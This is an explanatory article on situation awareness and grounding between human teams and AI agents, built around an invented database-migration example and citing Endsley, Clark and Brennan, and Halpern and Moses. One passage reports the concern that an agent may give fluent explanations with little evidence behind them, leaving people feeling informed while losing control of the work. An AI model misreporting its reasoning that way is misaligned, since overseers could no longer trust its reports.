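# Shared situation awareness and common ground between human teams and AI agents

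## What does a team need to know about an AI agent that works with it?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as file editors, search or messaging. Software developers were the first to give such agents a large share of their work, and other professions have followed. Lawyers, recruiters and finance staff at OpenAI now use an agent as their main AI tool, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). An agent that works inside a team brings back an old problem of teamwork, which is that people who depend on one another's work have to keep track of it and notice when someone else has lost track. The main theories of how they do this took shape around 1990 and were developed with people in mind.

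An invented example shows what can go wrong when a team includes an AI agent. On Monday, an engineer on a company's data team asks the agent to move the customer records to a new database format. The agent writes a conversion program, tests it on a copy and begins converting the real records in batches. On Tuesday morning, the human members of the team hold a call. The support specialist points out that invoices go out on Friday and the invoicing program can read only the old format, so the team postpones the move until the following week. The agent was not on the call and nobody tells it about the decision, so it keeps converting records as the engineer asked.

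The people in this story know too little about the agent to carry out their own decision. They need to know what it has done (which records it has already converted), what it is doing now, and what it plans to do next, especially when it will switch the company's other programs to the new format. They have to change converted records back to the old format before Friday and stop any batch that is running, but they only have to cancel a switch that is still planned.

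The agent has too little information about the team. It has the goal as the engineer worded it, but not the decision to postpone the move or the reason for it. It needs both. If someone had told it only that the move was off until next week, it could not have determined whether to stop harmless work too, such as further tests on the copy. If it also had the reason, it could continue testing and leave the real records alone. It also needs to be told the roles in the team, including whether a message from the support specialist is enough to halt the work or the engineer or team lead has to confirm it.

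In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Microsoft researchers Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) draw a similar list from research on human teamwork. People and agents who act together should know who knows what, who can do what and whom to rely on. Their goals, plans and responsibilities should be clear enough to act on, and they should interpret information in light of the reasons and assumptions behind it. When the researchers write that an agent "understands" something, they are referring only to the representations it keeps and the actions it produces. "Know" can be used in the same limited sense.

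Lindley and colleagues note that in earlier research on explaining AI systems to their users, the person often learned about the system, but the system kept no model of the person. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that both the humans and the agents in a team need situation awareness, which for a person means grasping what is going on and what will happen next. They also think that agents already model the people they work with by inferring their preferences and intentions. That would be of limited help to the team in the example, because an agent can guess the engineer's preferences well and still not know what five people decided on Tuesday.

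### How an agent works

An agent consists of a model, a set of tools and a loop that connects them. The model reads and produces text, and cannot open a database by itself. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, gives the model a list of tools and carries out the calls the model makes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though these phases blend together.

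On Monday the loop might run as follows. The model reads the engineer's request and calls a tool that lists the tables in the database. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads. The model then retrieves some sample records, writes a first version of the conversion program, runs it on the copy, reads the error message and corrects the program. This can go on for dozens of steps, until the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call. Nobody sets the steps in advance, because each depends on the result of the previous one. An agent can write a plan for people to read, but the next error message may change it. Lou and colleagues call this trajectory uncertainty, meaning that nobody can fully settle the agent's path before the work ends.

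At each step, the model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. In Claude Code, the window holds the conversation, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and any standing instructions. Other information has no effect on the model until a tool fetches it or a person types it in. Tuesday's decision is outside the window, but someone could add it with one sentence. A user of Claude Code can type a correction while the agent is working, and the model receives it as soon as the current tool calls finish, before its next step. Pressing the escape key stops the agent at once. The team can therefore correct the agent easily, but the engineer has the session open, and the other four may each assume that the engineer has already told the agent about the decision.

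When a long job fills the context window, Claude Code compacts the conversation, which Anthropic explains means replacing the full text with a summary. The summary keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code, but may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Suppose the engineer wrote on Monday, in the middle of a long message, that the agent should not touch closed accounts. By Tuesday that instruction may no longer be in the window, while the engineer remembers giving it and sees no reason to repeat it. People who work with an agent for a long time therefore need to know what is still in its context window, as well as what they once told it. Anthropic advises them to put lasting rules in a context file, which the agent reads at the start of each session.

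A session is one continuous transcript of messages and tool calls. Each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window that doesn't include earlier conversations. If the engineer opens a new session on Wednesday and asks how the move is going, the agent doesn't have Monday's request in its context window and has to work out the current state from the database and any files it finds.

Agents can keep some information between sessions. A user can reopen an old session and continue it. Claude Code also saves its own notes as it works and loads up to the first 200 lines of them when a new session starts. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that seem to run continuously but are inactive most of the time. An event, such as a message or a scheduled task, starts the agent, which works, saves a record of what happened and becomes inactive again. In all these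 arrangements, the agent keeps only what a person or program has stored, whereas a human colleague also picks up a great deal that nobody writes down.

The agent's memory is far better than a colleague's in one respect, because Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a log file on the user's computer. The engineer can use this log to find out what the agent did on Monday night, provided that somebody reads it. Reading it can be laborious, as *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) shows. Blahunka, who develops an iPhone app, had agents build 11 features in a run of 14.6 hours and wanted to know where the time had gone. Blahunka gave another agent the transcripts of the 11 agents that wrote the features, 22 reviews by other models, the session of a managing agent and the history of changes to the code. That agent found that the model had been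 at work for only 26% of the time, and estimated that it had put about 10% of the time in the wrong category. This is one developer's measurement of one night, but it shows that even with a complete record, a person may need a somewhat inaccurate machine summary to learn what is in it.

The log also cannot undo the agent's actions. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that a user can return to an earlier state, but Anthropic warns that this does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases. The team in the example could use the log to find the converted records, but would need a backup or a second conversion to restore them. The number of records to restore would grow with every hour of delay.

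### How an agent differs from a human colleague

Human colleagues miss calls too. A contractor in another time zone might also have worked through Tuesday on an outdated instruction. AI agents differ from human colleagues mostly in degree, but the differences are big enough to change how a team has to organise itself.

An agent can do a lot of work before anyone checks it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total working time had been less than the people's. The figure counts running time, which is a poor measure of useful output. It also comes from a company that builds agents and has every reason to use them heavily, and most teams will be well below it.

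In early 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Only the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in January. A person can easily follow an agent that responds every 45 seconds. The job in the example, which runs from Monday into Tuesday, is one of the rare long cases, in which a person has time to attend a meeting, change the plan and forget that the agent is still running.

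A team can lose track of an agent's work because there is so much of it, even when nobody changes the plan. Lindley and colleagues studied a machine-learning research team between February and June 2026, through a workshop, interviews with seven members and a follow-up survey. Members reported that agents increased the amount of code and analysis the team produced, which widened the gap between what existed and what any one person understood. The study relied on these reports and did not measure the gap. The gap matters because people still often have to step in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the share in March, though OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have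 changed which tasks they give the agents. In the other 54% of cases the agent failed or somebody intervened, and a person who intervenes first has to find out where the work stands.

Agents also miss most of what people say to one another. In the clearest case in Lindley and colleagues, members of a small scientific team that works with biological data liked to gather around one agent session, discuss the agent's questions and settle the answers together. Once, three people gave three different answers to the same question, so the team did not yet have a view that the agent could have learned beforehand. By the end of such sessions, the members had common ground, meaning knowledge they all had and knew they shared. But only some of the discussion went into the prompt or the written specification, which often left out the objections, the side decisions and the group's reasons for its answers.

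Giving an agent a transcript of every call may not keep it up to date with the team's thinking. Lindley and colleagues tried something close to this in their own workspace, which held 186 meeting transcripts by the time they wrote. Their agents turned first to the written goals and specifications, which often stayed the same while the team's thinking changed, and the researchers found it hard to tell what an agent had taken into account. These are small qualitative cases, one of them the researchers' own, and they cannot show how common the problem is, but they make it doubtful that a recording of Tuesday's call, filed with all the others, would have stopped the conversion.

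Usage data give a rough idea of how often people bring such news to an agent. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause, and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 5% changed the requirements mid-task. Postponing the database move would belong to the 5%. The data leave out changes that nobody told the agent about, because those cause no interruption.

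Unlike a person, an agent can also run as several copies at once. The main session can start subagents, which work in their own context windows and return a summary, so even the main session lacks the details of their work. Anthropic also offers agent teams, an experimental feature in which several independent sessions share a task list and send one another messages. Other users simply open more sessions themselves. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI says the heaviest 1% of users among its own staff regularly generate more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. If the engineer had opened three separate sessions on Monday, one for each group of customers, telling "the agent" to stop on Tuesday would have stopped only a third of the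 work.

The copies may also differ from one month to the next. A new version of the model, a change in its instructions, an added tool or a longer memory can each alter how an agent handles the same request, sometimes without its users noticing. Lou and colleagues contrast this with human teammates, who are less free to change course because they share norms and must answer for what they do. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment. Teams learn what to expect of a colleague by working with them, but what they learn about an agent may no longer hold after it changes. If the engineer let the agent run overnight because it had paused before every risky step in the spring, the current version may no longer pause.

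## What is team situation awareness, and how is it measured when one member is an AI agent?

The best-known account of situation awareness divides it into three levels. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley developed it from the late 1980s, largely through work on fighter aircraft, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses her 1988 definition. The first level is "the perception of the elements in the environment", the second is comprehending what those elements mean, and the third is projecting how they will soon change. An engineer who lets an agent run overnight because it used to pause before risky steps is making the third kind of judgment, a prediction about what a teammate will do.

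Suppose that by Tuesday morning the agent in the database example has converted 40,000 of 100,000 customer records. An engineer who checks the database perceives that number (level 1). An engineer who also knows about the invoicing program comprehends that it can no longer read those 40,000 records (level 2), and can project that the agent will finish before Friday, so no invoices will go out (level 3). The agent knows the exact count and can estimate when it will finish, but nobody has told it about the invoicing program, so it doesn't know what the count means for the team.

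Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force, define team situation awareness (SA) as the degree to which "every team member possesses the SA required for his ...". If a co-pilot knows something that the aircraft's commander also needs to know but doesn't, the team's SA is deficient. In the example, five people know on Tuesday that the move is off until next week. The agent doesn't know this but needs to, because it is converting the records, so the team's SA is poor by this definition.

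Shared situation awareness is narrower. Endsley and Jones define it as the degree to which team members have "the same SA on shared SA requirements", meaning the matters that more than one member needs to know about. The support specialist has no use for the agent's error messages, and sending them would only make the useful news harder to find. The engineer and the agent both need to know which records the agent has converted and whether it should continue. The National Academies note that some researchers call this common ground. The two differ, though, because the engineer and the agent could have the same picture of Friday's invoices without either having any sign that the other has it.

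Both kinds of awareness change by the hour, whereas a shared mental model changes slowly. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the research, describes mental models as long-term knowledge that people use to describe, explain and predict the world. Teammates share one when they have similar knowledge of their task and of each other's part in it. Knowing that invoices go out every Friday is part of the mental model, while knowing that the agent has reached record 40,000 is part of situation awareness. For a language model, the nearest counterpart to a mental model is what it learned in training together with its standing instructions. These may include a lot about invoicing in general but not the fact that this company sends its invoices on Fridays.

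People with similar mental models draw similar conclusions from the same data, so they have less to explain to one another. Endsley and Jones cite a 1991 study by Mosier and Chidester in which the better aircrews communicated less often than the poorer ones, and they think shared mental models are the likely reason. Another researcher, Duffy, asked why a team should have several members if they all think alike. Endsley and Jones answer that the models need only enough in common for members to understand and predict the actions that affect one another's work.

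### What helps a team to share a picture

Endsley and Jones group what supports a team's awareness under four headings. Requirements are what the members need to share, including basic data, what one member's progress means for another's goals, and what teammates will do next. Devices are the means of sharing this information, such as speech, gestures, shared displays and a shared environment. Mechanisms are chiefly shared mental models. Processes are the team's working habits, such as checking that everyone understands the situation the same way before continuing.

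An AI agent is most disadvantaged in devices, the means by which teammates share information, which include being able to see the same surroundings. Endsley and Jones describe a driver and a passenger who are talking when traffic suddenly becomes dangerous. The passenger sees the road and the driver's tense muscles, and stops talking. Someone who couldn't see them would keep talking, distract the driver and wonder why no reply came. An AI agent can miss similar cues from its team. Five people who leave a call looking worried will slow down without being told to, but the agent cannot see their faces.

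Working habits can make up for some of this. Endsley and Jones report a 1996 exercise in which teams had to find objects, carry out a simulated bombing mission and reach a meeting point on time. The organisers gave each member slightly different information and built in traps. Some teams first watched a video that walked them through the mission. They did very well as long as events matched the video, but fell into the traps far more often than other teams. The effective teams checked with each member at every step. In the ineffective ones, a member with a firm but false belief would mislead the others, while members with contrary information kept it to themselves. These are the organisers' observations, and Endsley and Jones give no counts. An AI agent's detailed written plan might create false expectations in the same way as the video, though the exercise did not involve AI agents.

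### Agreement can exceed accuracy

Two teammates may agree because they are both right or because they have made the same mistake. Suppose an experimenter interrupts the work, asks the engineer and the agent the same ten questions, and compares their answers with the facts. The invented results below cover each case that Endsley and Jones distinguish.

| Outcome | Number of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
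| Both right | 4 | Which format are the records moving to? |
| Only the engineer right | 1 | Is the move still on for this week? |
| Only the agent right | 1 | How many records are in the new format? |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1 | When will the current batch finish? |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | Did last night's backup succeed? |

The engineer and the agent each answer five of the ten questions correctly, so each has an accuracy of 50%. They give the same answer to seven, so their agreement is 70%. Endsley and Jones consider a shared mistake the most dangerous case, because no disagreement prompts anyone to look again. Their example is an aircrew that stays lost until an alarm warns of a mountain that should not be on its route. The engineer and the agent might discover their mistake only when they try to restore the records from a backup that does not exist. A mixed team can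 easily make a shared mistake like this. If the engineer knows about the backup only from the agent's summary, their agreement is no evidence that the backup succeeded.

Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, score such answers more strictly, counting awareness as shared only when it is also accurate. The engineer and the agent would then score 40%. They also want scores to reflect false beliefs as well as gaps. In their example, seven facts are true and a person reports seven items, but two of those items are false and two of the true facts are missing. This matters for language models, which can produce a list that looks complete whether or not every item is correct.

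Even a strict score can mislead if it gives every question the same weight. Saner and colleagues point out that some errors are fatal on their own, while others do damage only in combination. An agent that answered nine of ten questions correctly would score 90%, but if its one error was about whether the move was going ahead, it would still stop Friday's invoices.

Saner and colleagues studied 17 people training to coordinate military rescues. They expected pairs closely linked to the central coordinating team to share the most awareness, but instead found more shared awareness among people further from the centre. The group was small and entirely human, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that an agent at the centre of a team's messages will understand the situation the same way as everyone else.

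### Whose awareness is it?

Endsley and Jones wrote in 1997 that situation awareness exists only in human minds, which, taken literally, would exclude the agent. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, instead assign awareness to the whole system of people and equipment. They define it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system".

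Stanton and colleagues' main example is a fire crew. A handheld gas analyser detects a toxic gas and shows that its level is above a threshold. The firefighter carrying the device reads the display, concludes that the building is dangerous and decides to leave. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, infers that the whole crew is at risk and switches to a defensive response. Each has a different view of the scene because each has a different job, but the views are compatible even though nobody gives a full briefing. Stanton and colleagues argue that looking for shared awareness could draw attention to the wrong parts of a task, since members mostly need compatible knowledge and their views overlap only briefly.

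In the database example, the system as a whole had everything it needed on Tuesday. The support specialist knew about the invoices, the agent's log held the number of converted records, and the engineer could have stopped the agent with one key. But the information never reached the place where it would have changed the work. Stanton and colleagues' account therefore suggests repairing the connection between the parts of the system, for instance with a program that blocks changes to customer records in the days before an invoice run, even if the agent doesn't know the reason.

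Nancy Cooke and Jamie Gorman place a team's situation awareness in what its members do together. Their 2006 paper with Winner, quoted by Saner and colleagues, defines it as "coordinated perceptions and coordinated actions". A person's actions affect what there is to perceive, so on this view, listing the facts each member knows misses most of what keeps a team informed. A researcher who took this view would change the plan halfway through the job and observe whether team members passed on the news.

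In 1995 Endsley distinguished situation awareness, a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, the process of reaching it, in a passage that Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* reproduces. In 2015, replying to critics who considered the model static, Endsley pointed to its feedback loop, in which people gather information, act on their surroundings and gather information again. Endsley and Jones limit shared awareness to the matters that members have in common, so the criticism that team members do not need identical knowledge is also weaker than it seems.

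Researchers still disagree over whether equipment can be aware of anything. Stanton and colleagues claim only that the gas analyser holds relevant information. An AI agent also uses the information it holds to choose its next action. In 2022 a National Academies committee chaired by Endsley wrote that AI systems will need situation awareness of the world, their teammates and themselves. The dispute matters less to someone running a team. *State-Of-Science* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2017), a review by researchers from several of these schools, concluded that no single approach suits every problem and that researchers should match the model to the problem.

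### Three ways to measure it

The choice of theory affects the choice of test. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that military testers often have to show that a new system maintains or improves its operators' awareness, but have no single standard method for doing so. Three methods illustrate the main options, and each has its own difficulties when one team member is a language model.

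Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers first analyse what a person doing the job needs to perceive, comprehend and project, then write questions about those needs. They run a simulation and freeze it at moments the participant cannot predict. The screens go blank, the participant answers from memory, and the simulation resumes. The researchers later compare the answers with the simulator's record of the true state. If several team members answer the same questions, the researchers can also calculate how much their answers agree. Saner and colleagues list tests of the method in aviation, air traffic control, power plants and military operations.

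Before language models, Gonzalez et al. considered using SAGAT to evaluate the situation awareness of a computer model of human cognition. Freezing the work is easy with an AI agent, because an experimenter can copy the agent's transcript, put the questions to the copy and let the original continue unaffected. Experimenters can't do this with a pilot, whose attention may shift to whatever the questions were about.

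Deciding what counts as the agent's memory is harder. If the experimenter blocks its tools, the test measures only what is in the context window. If the agent may use them, it can look up the number of converted records and answer correctly, but then the test measures whether it can find information when asked, and on Tuesday nobody asked. The wording of a question can also hint at the answer, since "Has the team postponed the move?" suggests that it might have. Even a correct answer does not guarantee that the agent will act on it, so an experimenter would have to compare its answers with its next steps.

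Self-rating is easier to carry out. In a common version, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, people rate how much attention the situation demands, how much attention they have to give and how well they understand what is going on. The score is understanding minus the amount by which demand exceeds supply. An engineer who rates understanding at 6, demand at 5 and supply at 4 gets 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. People cannot report what they do not know they have missed, and neither can a language model. A model's "supply of attention" also has no clear meaning. On Tuesday morning the agent has a clear goal, a working program and no errors, so it would probably rate its understanding highly.

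Gorman, Cooke and their colleagues developed Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST), which measures team situation awareness without questioning the members. The experimenter introduces an unexpected obstacle, such as a broken communication link between two members. Observers record who notices it first-hand, who tells whom, what the members do about it together and whether they overcome it. In *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, Grimm and colleagues scored teams by the obstacles they overcame in an experiment with remotely piloted aircraft, in which some teams had an artificial pilot.

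CAST suits mixed teams because experimenters can use it without deciding what an AI system can be aware of. To apply it to the database team, an experimenter could reveal the invoicing problem to the support specialist alone, then record who tells whom and whether the agent stops before the next batch. The outcome alone would not show why a team failed, since the specialist might have said nothing or the agent might have ignored the message. Only the detailed record of who told whom could distinguish these cases. A team might also succeed by luck, if the batch happened to finish early.

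### When members feel less like a team but do better

McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, compared teams with different numbers of human and AI members. They recruited 60 people online to play NeoCITIES, a simulation in which three players handle emergencies in an imaginary city. One player controls the police, another the fire service and another the hazardous-materials unit. Many emergencies need vehicles from more than one service in a particular order. The study included ten teams of each type: three humans, two humans with one AI, one human with two AIs, and three AIs. Every team played five rounds of about five minutes.

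McNeese and colleagues trained the AI players over 200,000 runs of the simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error for a reward. The AI players were not language models. They received the position of every vehicle and emergency, but could not use the human players' chat window.

The all-AI teams scored highest. The two kinds of mixed team scored about the same as each other, roughly 17% lower, and the all-human teams got about half the mixed teams' score. McNeese and colleagues measured team situation awareness by whether vehicles arrived in the right order and close together in time. On this measure the all-human teams again scored lowest, and the other three kinds did not differ significantly.

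After the last round, the human players rated their team's shared knowledge, trust and interaction, and McNeese and colleagues combined the answers into a score for perceived team cognition, from 0 to 100. All-human teams had the highest average, 74.82, even though they performed worst. Teams with one AI member averaged 43.78, about 41% lower, and teams with two averaged 43.

McNeese and colleagues conclude that perceived team cognition did not predict performance, but in their pooled analysis of the 30 teams that had human members, higher ratings of team cognition went with lower scores. This would be expected if the AI players were better at the game, because replacing people with them would raise the score and lower the ratings. The analysis cannot show whether, among teams with the same make-up, those with higher ratings did better or worse.

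The questionnaire also penalized silent teammates by including items on whether teammates had good listening skills and tried to express their opinions, which the AI players had no means of doing. A language-model agent can chat, and might earn much higher ratings without being any more useful. The measure of situation awareness is hardly independent of the team's score, because it depends on vehicles arriving on time and in order, which is also how a team earns points. The experiment still gives a good reason to test what the team knows rather than rely on people's sense of shared understanding. Its results are less informative about agents such as the one converting the database, because the AI players could see everything that mattered and no one changed the goal in a meeting they had missed.

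### Where the theory is still incomplete

A 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley, which the National Academies cite, found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. The National Academies committee identified five research gaps for teams that include AI. It called for better ways to keep people aware of what AI systems are doing, and for ways to improve shared awareness across different teams, tasks and timescales. It asked whether an AI system coordinates better if it tracks its human teammates' state, and whether it helps for the system to track its own limits, a form of self-awareness that the committee said does not imply consciousness. It also called for AI systems that can represent a whole situation and predict how it will develop, since most systems at the time handled only simple parts of a task.

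Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, describe people and AI systems with the same structure. Each has a cycle in which a mental model guides action, action explores or changes the world, and the results revise the model. The team has a third cycle, in which members share parts of what they know to form a joint understanding and use it to plan and divide the work. Their separate actions then change the world that all of them face. In the database example, the agent's own cycle ran perfectly on Tuesday, with each batch confirming that the program worked. The joint understanding changed during the call, but no one passed the change on to the agent, so it did not enter the agent's cycle. The framework helps locate such a break, but Gao and colleagues derive it from earlier theories and do not test it in an experiment.

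Researchers have since asked whether the theory holds for agents that choose their own course of action. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, kept Endsley's model and added the conditions that members have clear roles and can change roles when circumstances require it. By 2026, Lou and colleagues still used the three levels to describe what people and agents need to know, but questioned the assumption that a team that keeps exchanging information will come to agree. An agent can change its plans and habits, and it may also give a fluent explanation with little evidence behind it. Repeated updates might then worsen a misunderstanding, and people might feel well informed while losing control of the work.

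They propose to measure what they call projection congruence, which is how far a person and an agent expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing aims. The engineer and the agent might both expect the conversion to finish on Wednesday. But if a batch began to fail, the engineer might prefer to stop and keep the old records intact, while the agent might continue in order to meet the deadline. Questions about the present state of the database would not reveal that difference.

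Endsley's theory came from air combat, where situations change quickly and opponents try to be unpredictable, so it already accounts for changing plans. It is harder to apply to an AI teammate that changes with each new version, because Endsley and Jones expected crews to learn to predict one another through joint training and experience. Researchers could test how serious this problem is by asking an engineer and an agent, before each stage of a job, what the next steps will be and what to give up first if time runs short. They could repeat this over several months and at least one change of model to see whether the answers become more or less alike.

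## How do partners establish that they have understood each other?

Asking an engineer and an agent the same questions can show whether they expect the same things, but not how they came to agree or whether either has evidence that the other agrees. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain how people in conversation come to agree and get evidence that they have. Two pianists playing a duet have to agree on the piece and keep time with each other. For both, they rely on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share and are aware of sharing. Clark and Brennan use "grounding" for the process by which partners add what one of them has just said to their common ground.

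### Presenting and accepting

In one of Clark and Brennan's recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. Although the man uttered his question at the start, he did not succeed in asking it until she understood it. Clark and Brennan therefore divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases, both of which are needed to complete it. In the presentation phase, one person says something and looks for evidence that the partner has understood it. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives that evidence.

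Suppose the engineer in the database example remembers the agent after Tuesday's call and types "Hold off on the move until next week." This message is a presentation. The agent replies that it will wait until next week to switch the company's other programs to the new format, and will finish converting the records in the meantime. The reply shows the engineer that the agent took "the move" to mean only the final switch. The engineer types a correction: "Stop converting too. Invoices go out on Friday and the invoicing program can't read the new format."

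The correction is a new presentation, which the agent also has to accept. The agent stops the batch, reports that it has converted 42,000 records and asks whether to change them back. That question is good evidence that the agent has connected the invoices with the converted records. The engineer answers "Yes, by noon on Thursday", and the agent accepts the answer by starting to change the records back.

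If the agent had replied "Understood" to the first message, the engineer would have noticed nothing wrong, because that reply fits either meaning of "the move". Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding rather than assuming it until someone complains. The most obvious kind is an acknowledgement, such as "understood", "uh huh" or a nod. A relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question, is more informative because it shows how the partner interpreted the words. The most basic kind is continued attention, which a speaker can see in a listener's gaze.

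Confirming understanding could go on forever, because every "yes" is another utterance that somebody has to accept. In Clark and Brennan's account, a relevant next turn avoids this by showing understanding while moving the conversation on, so it doesn't need a separate reply.

Partners also aim for what Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion, a mutual belief that they have understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which is well short of perfect understanding. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit would have made it useless. For a similar reason, the engineer would want the agent to repeat "noon on Thursday", but not to confirm every detail of its program. Partners can also set different criteria. When a father teaches a five-year-old to work a machine, the child may be satisfied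 long before the father is. An agent that starts work after one short message may likewise be applying a lower criterion than its human partner.

Partners also try to minimise the total work they do between them, from the first words to mutual acceptance. Clark and Brennan use this principle of least collaborative effort to replace an older one, that a speaker should find words both brief and clear enough to understand at once. Saying something rough and letting the partner query it is often less work than planning a perfect sentence. "Hold off on the move" was rough, but correcting it once took the engineer less effort than writing a paragraph to define "the move" would have. This saves effort only if the partner reveals its interpretation before acting on it, and experiments have tested how often language models do so.

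### How the medium changes the effort

Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect grounding and compare seven media, from face-to-face conversation to letters. The last two columns below apply their definitions to an agent.

| Property | Meaning | Meeting in one room | Chat with an agent | Agent's action log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Partners share the same physical surroundings | Yes | No | No |
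| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | No, if typed | No |
| Cotemporality | One receives a message at about the time the other produces it | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No | No |
| Sequentiality | Their turns stay in order | Yes | Mostly | There are no turns |
| Reviewability | The recipient can go back to a message | No | Yes | Yes |
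| Revisability | The sender can change a message before the partner sees it | No | Yes | No |

Each missing property makes some way of grounding take more effort. In a meeting, the support specialist can frown halfway through a sentence and the engineer will rephrase it, but a correction typed to a working agent has to wait until its current tool calls finish. Without shared surroundings, the engineer has to name a table in the database instead of pointing at it.

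When partners don't receive each other's messages promptly, relying on the other person to fix a misunderstanding becomes harder, so Clark and Brennan expect people to revise more before sending. An engineer who leaves an agent to work overnight is in much the same position as someone posting a letter, even if the same chat window allowed quick corrections that afternoon.

The log is a one-way medium, more like a book than a conversation, and Clark and Brennan set such media aside. An engineer who reads the log learns what the agent did, but the agent gets no evidence that anyone has read it.

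### Why it is not enough for both to know

Suppose the agent finds the notes of Tuesday's call in a shared folder, but the notes don't list who attended. The engineer and the agent both know that the team has postponed the move, but neither knows that the other knows. If the engineer types "keep to the schedule", the agent cannot tell whether this means Monday's schedule or the new one.

Clark and Marshall's 1981 chapter *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* describes a similar case. Ann and Bob read in a newspaper that the cinema is showing *A Day at the Races* that night. A later edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*, and Bob circles the correction in red. Ann then sees the circled correction, but Bob doesn't know that she has. Both know the right film, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Yet if she asks whether he has seen the film showing tonight, he will probably think she means *A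 Day at the Races*.

Clark and Marshall then add further glimpses of the newspaper, so that Bob knows that Ann knows that he knows, but each time they find another way he could misunderstand her question. Ann would apparently have to check an endless list: that she knows which film is showing, that Bob knows, that Bob knows that she knows, and so on. Yet people take only a few seconds to say things like "the film tonight".

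*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives these levels a notation. Eφ means that everyone in the group knows the fact φ, and E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it. The fact is common knowledge, written Cφ, if Eᵏφ holds for every positive integer k. The weakest level is distributed knowledge, which the members would have only if they pooled what each of them knows. On Tuesday morning, the data team and its agent had only distributed knowledge of how many records the invoicing program could no longer read.

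The higher levels can affect what people are able to do. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. In the two-child version, each child sees mud on the other's forehead but can't see their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and keeps asking whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes, so both say yes the second time.

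In the muddy children puzzle, two children with muddy foreheads can each see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy themselves. Both answer no the first time and yes the second. Each could already see that at least one child was muddy, but the public announcement let each know that the other knew it too. If the father had said nothing, or had told each of them privately, they would have kept answering no. Similarly, when a team posts a decision where the engineer and the agent can both see it, and each can tell that the other has seen it, each knows that the other knows about the decision. Informing them separately would not achieve this.

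### The coordinated attack problem

For some tasks, no finite number of levels is enough. In a problem that Halpern and Moses take from the computer scientist Jim Gray, two generals are camped on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. The first general proposes to attack at dawn but cannot be sure that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but cannot be sure that it arrived.

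A short proof shows that further confirmations don't help. Suppose the generals have a plan under which they sometimes attack, never attack alone, and never attack if no message gets through. Some case in which they attack must have the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message delivered in that case cannot tell whether it arrived, so that general would also attack if the enemy had captured that messenger and every later one. The other general would attack too, since neither ever attacks alone. But they would then be attacking with one fewer delivered message than the minimum, which is a contradiction.

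Halpern and Moses generalise the result, showing that partners cannot gain common knowledge by exchanging messages that may get lost. Most of the engineer's dealings with the agent don't require common knowledge. For example, the agent can safely stop converting records before the engineer knows that it has stopped. The final switch is closer to the generals' problem. If the agent has to switch the customer records at the same moment as the specialist switches the invoicing program, either of them could stop the invoices by acting alone. A real team would probably accept that risk if it was small, and prepare a way to switch back.

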